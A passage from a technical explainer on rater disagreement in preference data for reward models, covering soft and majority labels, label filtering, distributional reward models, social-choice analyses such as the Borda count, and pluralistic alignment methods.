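The researchers also calculated a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. On a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", a disagreement between the two ends counts 16 times as much as a disagreement of one step. The weighted kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

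The share of diverging pairs partly depends on how many people judge each pair. If 15 percent of people would choose the less popular response in each pair, two raters will split on 26 percent of pairs and four raters on 48 percent. A figure such as 39 percent therefore means little without the number of raters.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, grouped into four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

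| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
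| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes and invented facts | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was a 356-word list of factors to consider, and the other was a 53-word answer that it depends on the person. Another prompt was only "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response was an introduction in the role of a server, and the other was a command prompt waiting for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request. When a user asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one response was that there were none, and the other began to list some.

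Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreements come from individual taste or unclear prompts rather than rater error. Factors such as length, technical level and unclear prompts influenced more than 75 percent of the disagreements. This casts serious doubt on the usual assumption that a dissenting label is a mistake.

The evidence for the causes is weaker than the evidence that raters disagree. The researchers developed the categories on 100 pairs from each dataset, and three of them then classified 50 more from each. They agreed only moderately (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). The causes are also the researchers' interpretations. Raters may have disagreed because two responses differed by 300 words, but the difference alone doesn't prove it, and some raters may have had no settled preference. Even so, mistakes and invented facts appeared in at most a quarter of the pairs, so factual errors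 probably don't explain most of the disagreement.

### Majority labels, separate labels and soft labels

Suppose three of four raters prefer response A to response B. A developer who takes a majority vote records only that A won. Keeping every label records three wins for A and one for B. A third option is a soft label, which records the share of raters who preferred A, $q = 0.75$, and uses it in the loss:

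$$-q\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-(1-q)\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

This is the average of the ordinary Bradley–Terry losses for the four labels. Soft labels and separate labels therefore have the same effect on training, except that separate labels give more weight to pairs with more raters. Both losses are lowest when A scores 1.1 higher than B, whereas the loss with the majority label keeps falling as the gap grows.

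Majority voting exaggerates preferences even when the network learns from many similar pairs. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer detailed answers to brief ones, and five raters judge each pair. The majority will favour the detailed answer in 84 percent of pairs. A model trained on the majority labels will learn a score gap of about 1.6, compared with 0.85 if it is trained on each rater's label. The larger gap affects the policy much like nearly halving the KL penalty on adding detail.

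Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models can distinguish pairs that raters disagree on from pairs they agree on. They trained Bradley–Terry models from an 8-billion-parameter language model and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels gave the response it scored higher an average 79 percent chance of winning when raters agreed, and 80 percent when they disagreed. When most raters had called the pair a tie, the average was 66 percent.

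The model predicted almost the same probability for pairs on which all raters agreed as for pairs on which three of four chose the same response. A prediction of 80 percent is reasonable for the split pairs, but the size of the model's score gap did not show which pairs were contested. Training on every label made the model less confident overall, with an average of 67 percent on agreed pairs, but the score gap still did not identify the contested ones.

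The contrast was clearer in a model trained to predict HelpSteer2's ratings. The scores it gave two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed, 1.22 when they disagreed and 0.86 for ties. The gap for contested pairs was still slightly closer to the gap for clear wins than to the gap for ties.

### Predicting a spread of scores

A reward model that gives each response one number has no separate way to express disagreement. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained distributional models, which predict a range of scores. One version predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response. During training, it treats the difference between two responses as normally distributed:

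$$r_A-r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A-\mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

The correlation $\rho$ accounts for how people tend to judge similar responses alike. The researchers based it on the share of raters who called the pair a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and one above 1.5 as a strong preference for A. The same thresholds with a minus sign apply to B.

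Suppose the average difference is 1. If its standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts that 16 percent of raters will strongly prefer A and almost nobody will prefer B. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that 40 percent will strongly prefer A and 11 percent will strongly prefer B. An ordinary reward model would give both pairs the same score gap.

The other version predicts how many raters will give a response each score from 1 to 5. It classifies a response as divisive if it predicts many 1s and many 5s.

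The table shows how often each model predicted raters' choices correctly and how well it detected strongly contested pairs. The detection score is the chance that, given one contested and one agreed pair, the model identifies the contested one. Guessing would score 0.50. For ordinary models, the researchers treated a small gap between the two scores in a pair as a sign of disagreement.

| Reward model | MultiPref: correct choices | MultiPref: detection | HelpSteer2: correct choices | HelpSteer2: detection |
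|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Spread of ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

Predicting a mean and standard deviation did not reduce accuracy and made contested pairs easier to detect. But a detection score of 0.62 means the model still picks the wrong pair nearly four times in ten. That might be good enough to choose which pairs to send to more raters, but not to discard pairs automatically. Zhang and colleagues suggested that developers could remove or specially handle contested cases during reinforcement learning, but left training a policy with these rewards to future work.

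They used the spread-of-ratings model to look for contested prompts in WildBench, a test in which a language model judges chatbots' answers. Among the 50 prompts it ranked most divisive, 21 had some chatbots answering and others refusing, and on those the judge always preferred the chatbot that answered. A developer whose policy is to refuse whenever some users would want a refusal would lose marks on all 21, even though people disagree about the right behaviour.

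When a dataset has only one label per pair, a developer has to estimate disagreement some other way. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (*Beyond the Binary*, 2024) asked a language model to judge each pair ten times and used the results to set a margin. The margin was 1 if all ten judgements matched, 0.6 if they split 8 to 2, and 0 if they split evenly. The reward model then had to score the two responses further apart when the judgements agreed more.

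When raters split evenly, a margin of 0 still pushes the two responses' scores apart in favour of the one the original rater chose, whereas a soft label does not.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested the method on 150 pairs, for which three people estimated how ten others would vote. On the 106 pairs whose prompts had several good answers, the correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. It barely changed on prompts with one correct answer. The test is small, and they acknowledge that repeated answers from one language model may vary for different reasons than people's answers do.

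### When to discard labels

Developers can also drop contested pairs, uncertain answers or unreliable raters. This should help if the labels are mistakes. But it removes difficult comparisons, from which the reward model may learn things it can't learn from obvious ones.

In the summarisation study, filtering the labels generally made the reward model less accurate. Raters had marked their confidence on a nine-point scale, and low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones but still worth including. Leaving out raters who agreed less often with the others did not help either. Even labels that are right only 65 percent of the time move the model in the right direction on average. The researchers had already dismissed their weakest raters, so they had less to gain from filtering than a developer with careless raters would.

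Gooding and Mansoor tested the effect of agreement more directly, using comparisons from the same study that had more than one label. In one pair, raters split 11 to 11 between two reasonable summaries of a question about a road trip. In another, all 22 preferred a clear account of a relationship problem to one that was hard to follow. The researchers trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a balanced mixture, and a random sample. They then measured how closely each model's scores matched experts' ratings of news summaries, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

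| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Balanced mixture | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Training on the balanced mixture also gave the most accurate predictions on 1,267 new comparisons, and training on the lowest-agreement set clearly gave the worst. Gooding and Mansoor argued that people agree most when one output is obviously better, so a model trained only on high-agreement pairs may learn superficial signs of quality.

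The table supports only part of this argument. High-agreement pairs were better than the balanced mixture for factual consistency, which matters a great deal in a summary. But the random and balanced sets had nearly the same mix of agreement levels, and they scored 0.69 and 0.35 for factual consistency, so differences of this size may depend on which 2,000 pairs a model is trained on. The firmest conclusion is that a developer shouldn't train only on contested pairs. The results give no strong reason to remove those pairs from a mixed dataset.

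The largest comparison of filtering methods, *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), is more favourable. Yeh and Li tested 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on the cleaned comparisons without a separate reward model, then used an existing reward model to score its answers.

The most successful method used a committee of six public reward models and removed a pair if more than half of them disagreed with its label. It was the only method that improved the average score on all four datasets.

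| Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove if most of the committee disagree | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse the label if most disagree | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove only if all six disagree | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |

Reversing suspicious labels usually did harm, which suggests that many of them were not simple mistakes. Some results are hard to explain, though. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six models reject roughly halved the score, while removing the pairs that most of them reject, which include all of the first group, raised it by a third. A developer would need to repeat the training runs before relying on results this uneven.

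These experiments also don't show what to do when people sincerely disagree. Yeh and Li define a bad label as one that picks the worse response, which assumes that one response is better. A committee of reward models is likely to treat a minority preference as an error, because reward models score two responses as far apart when people disagree about them as when they agree. If the reward model that scores the results tends to favor the same responses as the committee, removing minority preferences will look like an improvement.

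A developer can learn more about why raters disagree by having several of them label the same pairs. In the summarisation study, 10 to 20 percent of each rater's questions came from such a shared set. If a developer can afford 10,000 labels and uses 3,000 of them to label 1,000 pairs three times each, the data will cover 8,000 different pairs instead of 10,000. At the study's rate of 1.1 percentage points of accuracy per doubling of the data, this would lower accuracy by about a third of a point. But the developer could read the pairs that got conflicting labels and see whether the raters missed a fact, understood the prompt differently or wanted different things.

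### Instructions and rater training

If raters disagree because they understand the task differently, the developer can write clearer instructions. OpenAI's researchers compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few raters before writing instructions for everyone else. The instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose as the post, conciseness and matching the post's style. The researchers also told raters that there were no strict rules for trading one quality against another, and that they would learn how to do so through practice and feedback.

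New raters completed paid training in which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen, and why. The researchers kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Before comparing two summaries, raters also had to write down, without seeing the post, what each one seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss.

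The researchers described their goal as producing the best summaries "according to our judgments". The 77 percent agreement rate therefore mainly measures how well raters had learned the researchers' standard, not how well that standard matches what Reddit users want. Training raters to that standard was reasonable, because in an earlier project raters had approved summaries that the researchers considered poor. But it can hide differences in taste. If the researchers prefer short summaries and teach raters to choose them, the labels will agree even if half of all readers want more detail.

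Discussion also raises agreement. Researchers who had talked through the comparisons with one another agreed about 95 percent of the time, compared with 65 to 80 percent otherwise. Some may have noticed details they had missed, which makes the labels more accurate, but others may have given way to a colleague's taste, which doesn't.

Kraus and Kroll suggest that how a developer handles disagreement should depend on the task. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so the developer should correct any disagreement. Deciding what an ambiguous image shows leaves some room for reasonable disagreement. Deciding whether a sentence is sexist draws on people's experiences and beliefs, so the developer should keep the different answers. They recommend practice rounds, short tasks and a small pilot study to show whether clearer instructions would resolve the disagreements.

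They also warn against defining a vague idea too precisely, and repeat a story about UCLA researchers who classified television programmes by violence. The researchers' coding rules produced high agreement, but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

Unclear prompts need a different remedy. A developer could add to "Pretend you are a postgresql server" that the user will type database commands and wants to see the output. Raters would then probably agree, but real users will keep sending the vague version, and the reward model would not have been trained to handle it. The developer could instead keep the prompt as it is and tell raters how a good response should handle a vague request, such as by asking a question or covering both meanings.

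### Experts disagree too

Hiring experts should reduce disagreements about facts, but experts also have different standards. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine professionals who scored business proposals based on patents. Three were language-technology researchers and six worked in the IT industry. The paper reports no agreement rate among the nine, so its evidence of disagreement is indirect.

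Lin and colleagues used a language model to predict each expert's scores from the proposal and a description of the quality being scored. Before training on an expert's own scores, the model predicted 34 percent of one expert's scores exactly, but only 2 percent of another's. The experts therefore probably scored in quite different ways, though some of the gap may come from differences between the proposals they saw.

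The researchers then adjusted the model to imitate each expert, using a few of that expert's scores and a description of their background. Adding the expert's own written criteria made the predictions less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for one. The experts wrote these criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have been rationalising their earlier decisions. The result also comes from one small model and one method of adjusting it. Still, it suggests that others may not be able to reproduce experts' judgements from their written standards.

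Across the experts, the adjusted models matched 36 percent of scores for technical validity, but only 4 percent for innovativeness and 6 percent for whether the product met a real need. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to the outside knowledge and value judgements that the last two questions require.

Even the same expert's scores can change over time. When the experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5 percent of the scores stayed the same, although none moved by more than one point. Lin and colleagues suggest that, for subjective tasks, a model should represent several experts' views instead of imitating one.

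## Combining the rankings of people who want different things

A developer who trains one reward model on everyone's pooled comparisons is in effect holding an election. The raters are the voters, the outputs are the candidates, and the fitted scores are the result. The Bradley–Terry loss determines the voting rule, so most developers never consciously choose it.

### Two small elections

Suppose 60 percent of raters slightly prefer answer A to answer B, and 40 percent strongly prefer B.

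| Raters | Benefit from A | Benefit from B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 1 | 0 |
| 40 percent | 0 | 10 |

If each rater reliably picks the answer that benefits them more, A wins 60 of every 100 comparisons. The fitted reward model therefore scores A about 0.4 above B. But the average benefit is 0.6 for A and 4.0 for B.

More data would not help. If B were worth 1 to the minority instead of 10, every rater would make the same choices, but A would have the higher average, 0.6 against 0.4. No method that uses only the comparisons can pick the option with the higher average in both cases.

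The result would improve if raters sometimes chose the option they liked less. If each person followed the Bradley–Terry model with their own values, the majority would pick A only 73 percent of the time, while the minority would almost always pick B. B would then win 56 percent of the comparisons. The majority's mistakes show that their preference is weak, which can't be seen from the comparisons when raters always choose the option they prefer.

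In the other example, three equal groups rank three answers as follows.

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle, even though each rater's own ranking is consistent. Each answer wins half of its comparisons, so the fitted model gives all three equal scores and predicts an even split on every pair.

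The scores depend on how often raters compare each pair, even though nothing distinguishes the three answers here and equal scores seem fair. If the developer has raters compare A with B 300 times and each of the other pairs 100 times, that choice alone puts A first, about 0.4 above B, with C halfway between.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which voting rule the standard method follows. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's identity, the day of the week, the instructions the rater received, and passing errors of judgement.

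A hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college shows how combining rankings can harm a minority of users. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model is trained only on the conversations, without the users' incomes, so it learns to score information about the grant low. This saves most users a small annoyance but seriously harms the students who need the money.

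In a Borda count, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. For outputs, this amounts to the average share of raters who prefer an output to each of the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry fitting puts outputs in the same order as their Borda counts, under four conditions:

- There is unlimited data.
- Raters are equally likely to see any pair of outputs.
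- The reward model can give each output any score.
- The loss includes a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a best fit exists.

A property of logistic regression explains the result. Leaving out the small penalty, the best fit predicts exactly as many wins for each output as it really had:

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma(r_a-r_b)=\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b)$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. The left side increases with an output's score, so an output that wins more often must have a higher score. The penalty shrinks the scores but keeps their order.

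*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the Borda count can fail to choose an answer that beats every other answer head to head. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A wins 60 percent against both B and C, so its average win rate is 0.6. B wins 40 percent against A and 100 percent against C, so its average is 0.7 and the Borda count ranks it first. The fitted model also scores B about 0.3 above A.

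Without C, it would have scored A 0.4 above B, so adding C, which nobody prefers to B, reversed the order of A and B. Adding a near-copy of C would raise B's average further, to 0.8. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) mentions a reweighted Bradley–Terry loss that limits the influence of such near-copies.

Raters can also manipulate a Borda count. If the 60 percent falsely claim to prefer C to B, the averages become 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B, so A, their favourite, wins. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but users might if they know that their feedback trains the chatbot.

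Real training departs from the theorem's conditions. Most datasets have one pair of outputs per prompt, and the network applies what it learns from one prompt to others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also cites the objection that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce an unlimited number of outputs and changes as developers collect data. The Borda count is therefore an idealised description of what pooling does. The example with the 60 percent majority doesn't depend on the Borda count, because with only two answers the more popular one gets the higher score.

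Pooling people's rankings produces fitted scores that correctly order outputs by average benefit if people's departures from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every output. That assumption is plausible when the departures are random mistakes, but not in the Pell Grant example, where one topic divides people much more than others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that the Borda count in effect replaces the benefit each person gets from an answer with the answer's percentile in that person's own preferences. An answer that a student values a hundred times more than any other counts only as that student's top choice. This treats everyone equally and stops people from gaining influence by having extreme views, but it hides how urgently someone needs an answer. Collecting ratings and training on them by regression would recover the average benefit if everyone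 used the rating scale the same way. Even then, they warn, catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Testing the rule against voting axioms

Social choice theorists, who study collective decisions, judge voting rules by axioms, which are conditions that a good rule should meet. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of these axioms to reward models. Pareto optimality requires the reward model to score one output above another if every rater prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward model to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority of raters on every pair of outputs, if such a ranking exists and the model can produce it.

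The last example breaks majority consistency, because majorities support the ranking A, B, C but the fitted model puts B first. Pareto optimality holds if the reward model can assign any score to each output, but Ge and colleagues proved that Pareto optimality can fail when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Scores take this form when a developer freezes a language model and trains only a final layer.

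In a version of their construction with invented numbers, answers have two features, detail and courtesy. Answer a has 3 units of detail and 2 of courtesy, b has 2 of each, and c has 1 of each. Each answer has a near-copy with 0.1 units less detail, and the copy of c also has 0.05 units more courtesy. Sixty percent of raters value a unit of detail at 1 point and a unit of courtesy at 4. The other 40 percent subtract a point for each unit of detail and ignore courtesy.

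Everyone prefers the copy of c to c, the majority because it is more courteous and the minority because it is less detailed. But the best fit to all fifteen pairs gives about 0.22 points per unit of detail and 0.09 per unit of courtesy, so the copy scores slightly lower than c. This pair has little influence on the weights because the two answers are so similar.

A wide family of convex loss functions fails in the same way, so switching to another common loss does not avoid the problem. A loss that depends only on which output the majority prefers satisfies majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues showed that any such loss must fail Pareto optimality when rewards are linear.

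Their own rule satisfies both axioms. It gives each output a Copeland score, which is the number of rivals the output beats by majority vote. It considers only rankings that some set of feature weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among the outputs that these rankings allow in first place, it picks the one with the highest Copeland score, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. A computer can do this efficiently, but the developer needs to know, or estimate from samples, which output the majority prefers in every pair.

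Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they were not trying to outperform existing methods. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a method that works with incomplete rankings. On synthetic and real data, this method violated the two axioms less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model did.

These axioms concern only the order of the outputs, not the size of the gaps between their scores or how strongly people feel. A rule that meets both axioms still picks A in the example with the 60 percent majority.

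Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should use this theory beyond the final calculation, to guide which people give feedback, what kind they give, and how developers combine and use it. These choices can matter more than the formula. If low-income students had made up half the raters in the Pell Grant example, ordinary pooling might have worked. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, concludes more broadly that alignment requires fair principles for including people's different values.

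### What the alternatives require

Several methods avoid reducing everyone's preferences to one score, but each leaves the designer with a decision about whose preferences should count.

| Approach | What it must know about raters | What the designer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a spread of scores for each output | Only their choices, though several labels per pair help | How much to penalise outputs that divide people |
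| Train a set of reward models whose votes match the raters' split | Several labels per pair, but not who gave them | Which model serves which user |
| Train a reward model for each group | Each rater's group | Which groups to recognise |
| Train a reward model for each person | Which comparisons each person made | How far to follow an individual's wishes |
| Maximise the reward of the worst-off group | Each rater's group | The groups, and how to put their rewards on one scale |

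### A spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced the distributional reward models that Zhang and colleagues later adapted to detect contested pairs. One version predicts an average and a standard deviation, and a "categorical" version predicts a probability for each of several fixed scores.

The researchers tested both on a dataset from Anthropic in which half the comparisons were about which response was more helpful and half about which was less harmful. The reward model's input did not include which question the rater had answered. The researchers then gave it pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into answering harmful requests.

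| Reward model | Comparisons used | Prefers the harmful response | Picks the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, scored cautiously | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, scored cautiously | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

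Cautious scoring rates a response by the value that only 1 percent of its predicted distribution falls below. If the distributions are normal, a response with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 scores about −1.7. A response with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores about −0.2, so it ranks higher.

Predicting a distribution made jailbreaks slightly more successful unless the researchers also scored answers cautiously. Caution was right here because one of the two objectives was avoiding harm. On a question of taste, cautious scoring would favour bland answers that nobody dislikes, and in the Pell Grant example it could make the reward model give even lower scores to answers that mention the grant.

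A reliable spread is also hard to learn from comparisons. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every average and every deviation by ten leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. This rescaling doesn't change which response has the best cautious score. But with only one pair of responses per prompt, the model must infer two averages and two deviations from a single split of the votes.

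Their remedy is to add two "anchor" labels for each response, showing whether its quality is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2, and the chances of exceeding them are 84 and 16 percent. The only normal distribution that fits both figures has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

Anchors from an AI judge raised accuracy on RewardBench from 73.2 to 80.4 percent for a 3-billion-parameter language model trained on MultiPref. Bradley–Terry with soft labels scored 71.7 percent. On PPE-P, another test of reward models, the anchored model scored 58.2 percent, slightly below Bradley–Terry's 59.3. When trained on HelpSteer3, a newer dataset, the anchored model led on both tests.

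The anchor labels came from other reward models or AI judges, and the competing methods did not have them. Some of the gain may therefore come from this extra information about quality rather than from a better estimate of disagreement. The theory also treats each anchor label as the judgment of a random member of the population, but one AI judge's judgments do not show how much people's opinions vary.

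A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it can't represent people split into two camps. If half of all people would score an answer 0 and half would score it 4, the best-fitting normal distribution peaks at 2, a score nobody would give. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses diffusion, a technique best known from image generators. Its reward model starts with a random number and removes the noise in steps, guided by a frozen language model's representation of the prompt and response. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 possible scores, which can form two or more clusters.

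The researchers checked the clusters against the individual ratings in HelpSteer2. The model predicted separate clusters of helpfulness scores for 63.2 percent of the responses that had received both low and high ratings. It also did so for 37.6 percent of the responses whose ratings differed by at most one point, so clusters are weak evidence that a particular response is divisive. The model's predicted distributions were closer to the human helpfulness ratings than those of a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution for every response. For correctness ratings, the baseline was closer on two of three measures.

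The model averaged 66.2 on six scores from five standard tests, compared with 62.3 for ArmoRM, a conventional model trained on the same data. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model of similar size averaged 76.9, so better data probably matters more than a better distribution. In the main results that Wang, He and colleagues report, their model scored 58.6 on JudgeBench, below GPT-4o (59.8) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (64.8), although they write that it beat both.

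The predicted distribution was most useful for deciding when not to rely on the model. On one benchmark, setting aside the 30 percent of cases with the most uncertain verdicts raised accuracy on the rest by 4.6 to 7.3 percentage points. When the model had to choose an answer every time, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the average score improved its accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points.

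### A set of models that reflects the split

A spread of scores shows that people disagree, but not which opinions go together. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues instead train several reward models, each with its own consistent ranking. The set is calibrated if the weighted share of models that prefer one response to another matches the share of people who do. If 70 percent of people prefer A to B, models with 70 percent of the total weight should score A higher.

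A developer can then train a separate policy with each reward model. The developer could show users answers from several policies, let users choose a policy, or pick one at random for each request, with probability proportional to its weight.

Halpern and colleagues proved that a small set of reward models is enough for approximate calibration, and that removing the most extreme models does little damage. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so they build an approximate one, adding one model at a time. They train a model on the shares of raters who preferred each response, measure the remaining error, and train the next model to reduce it.

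On four datasets, two to four models together usually matched the raters' split better than any single model that always votes for the response it scores higher. This is a strict way to treat a single model, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict a 70–30 split exactly, but here it votes for the same response every time. The comparison is still relevant because a policy trained hard on one reward model will mostly produce whatever scores highest. The researchers compared how the reward models ranked sample responses, but did not train the policies. On MultiPref, some of the models ranked the responses very differently.

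This approach doesn't require recording who the raters are, but the results can be misleading without that information. Suppose half of people prefer brief answers to long ones, and half prefer formal answers to casual ones. The people who like brevity may also like formality, or they may prefer casual answers. The splits are the same either way, so a calibrated set may contain a combination of tastes that nobody has.

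Developers may also want to keep several answers when people agree that more than one is acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, illustrate this with the question of when Malaysia became independent. Both 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed, are defensible answers. In their study, 20 Malaysians judged answers to value-laden prompts based on Malaysian online discussions, marking each answer separately as acceptable or unacceptable. For 85 of 107 prompts (79 percent), at least two of three raters accepted two or more of the three answers. The researchers argue that choosing a single winner discards the other acceptable answers.

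However, raters accepted 65 percent of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The figure therefore shows that raters were easy to satisfy, not that the answers reflected different cultural viewpoints. Chua and colleagues also did not train a reward model. If raters like two answers equally, a Bradley–Terry model should give them similar scores, and the KL penalty then helps the policy keep producing both.

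### Groups, individuals and the worst-off

A developer who knows which raters are low-income students can train a separate reward model on their comparisons. This would solve the Pell Grant problem if the chatbot also knew which users were low-income students. But the approach assumes that a group's model represents that group well, which *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) warns is a strong assumption and difficult to test.

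*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the choice of group matters. The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses as less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as more emotionally aware than liberals did. The researchers then used the ratings to train seven language models without a reward model, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results.

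Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered the toxicity score by 0.035. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the emotional awareness score by 0.049. But members of the same group often disagreed. Within each group, Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was between 0.33 and 0.44.

How the researchers combined the ratings made a bigger difference.

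| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked about 53 percent better than majority voting. It also provided more training examples, since each response had 3.1 ratings on average, and the unanimous set was small because raters disagreed on about 85 percent of responses. But averaging worked nearly as well as keeping every rating, even though it left only one label per response, as majority voting did. Majority voting therefore seems to discard useful information about how toxic a response is. Ali and colleagues conclude that including more perspectives improves safety, but their experiment supports this only for toxicity as measured by one AI judge. Each trained model also still had one style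 of behaviour for all users.

Personalisation takes grouping to its limit by training a reward model for each user. This avoids defining groups, but leaves little data for each model. If 1,000 people provide 10,000 comparisons, that is an average of only ten each, so personalised models also have to use comparisons from people with similar tastes. Halpern and colleagues add that personalisation risks creating echo chambers, where users see only what they already agree with.

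A designer who must serve everyone with one policy can instead protect the group that does worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(y)\big]$$

Here $r_g$ is the reward model for group $g$, and $\pi$ is the policy. A method called MaxMin-RLHF is based on this idea.

In the example with the 60 percent majority, suppose the policy gives answer A with probability $q$. The majority gets an average benefit of $q$, and the minority gets $10(1-q)$. The worse-off group does best when these benefits are equal, at $q = 10/11$. The policy then gives A about 91 percent of the time, because the minority benefits ten times as much from B as the majority does from A. Maximising the average benefit across everyone would mean always giving B.

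If the designer rescales each group's rewards so that its favourite answer is worth 1, the worst-off rule gives A and B equally often. Comparisons don't show whether one group's point of reward is worth the same as another's, or where each group's zero should be, so the designer has to decide. The rule also ignores group size, so a group of 1 percent can have as much influence as one of 60 percent. Whoever draws the boundaries between groups therefore has a lot of influence over the result.

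### The case for one common standard

Every method depends on a decision by the designer. A developer could make that decision openly by publishing a specification of how the model should behave and asking raters to judge outputs against it rather than by their own preferences. OpenAI did something similar on a small scale when it trained raters of Reddit summaries to apply its researchers' standard.

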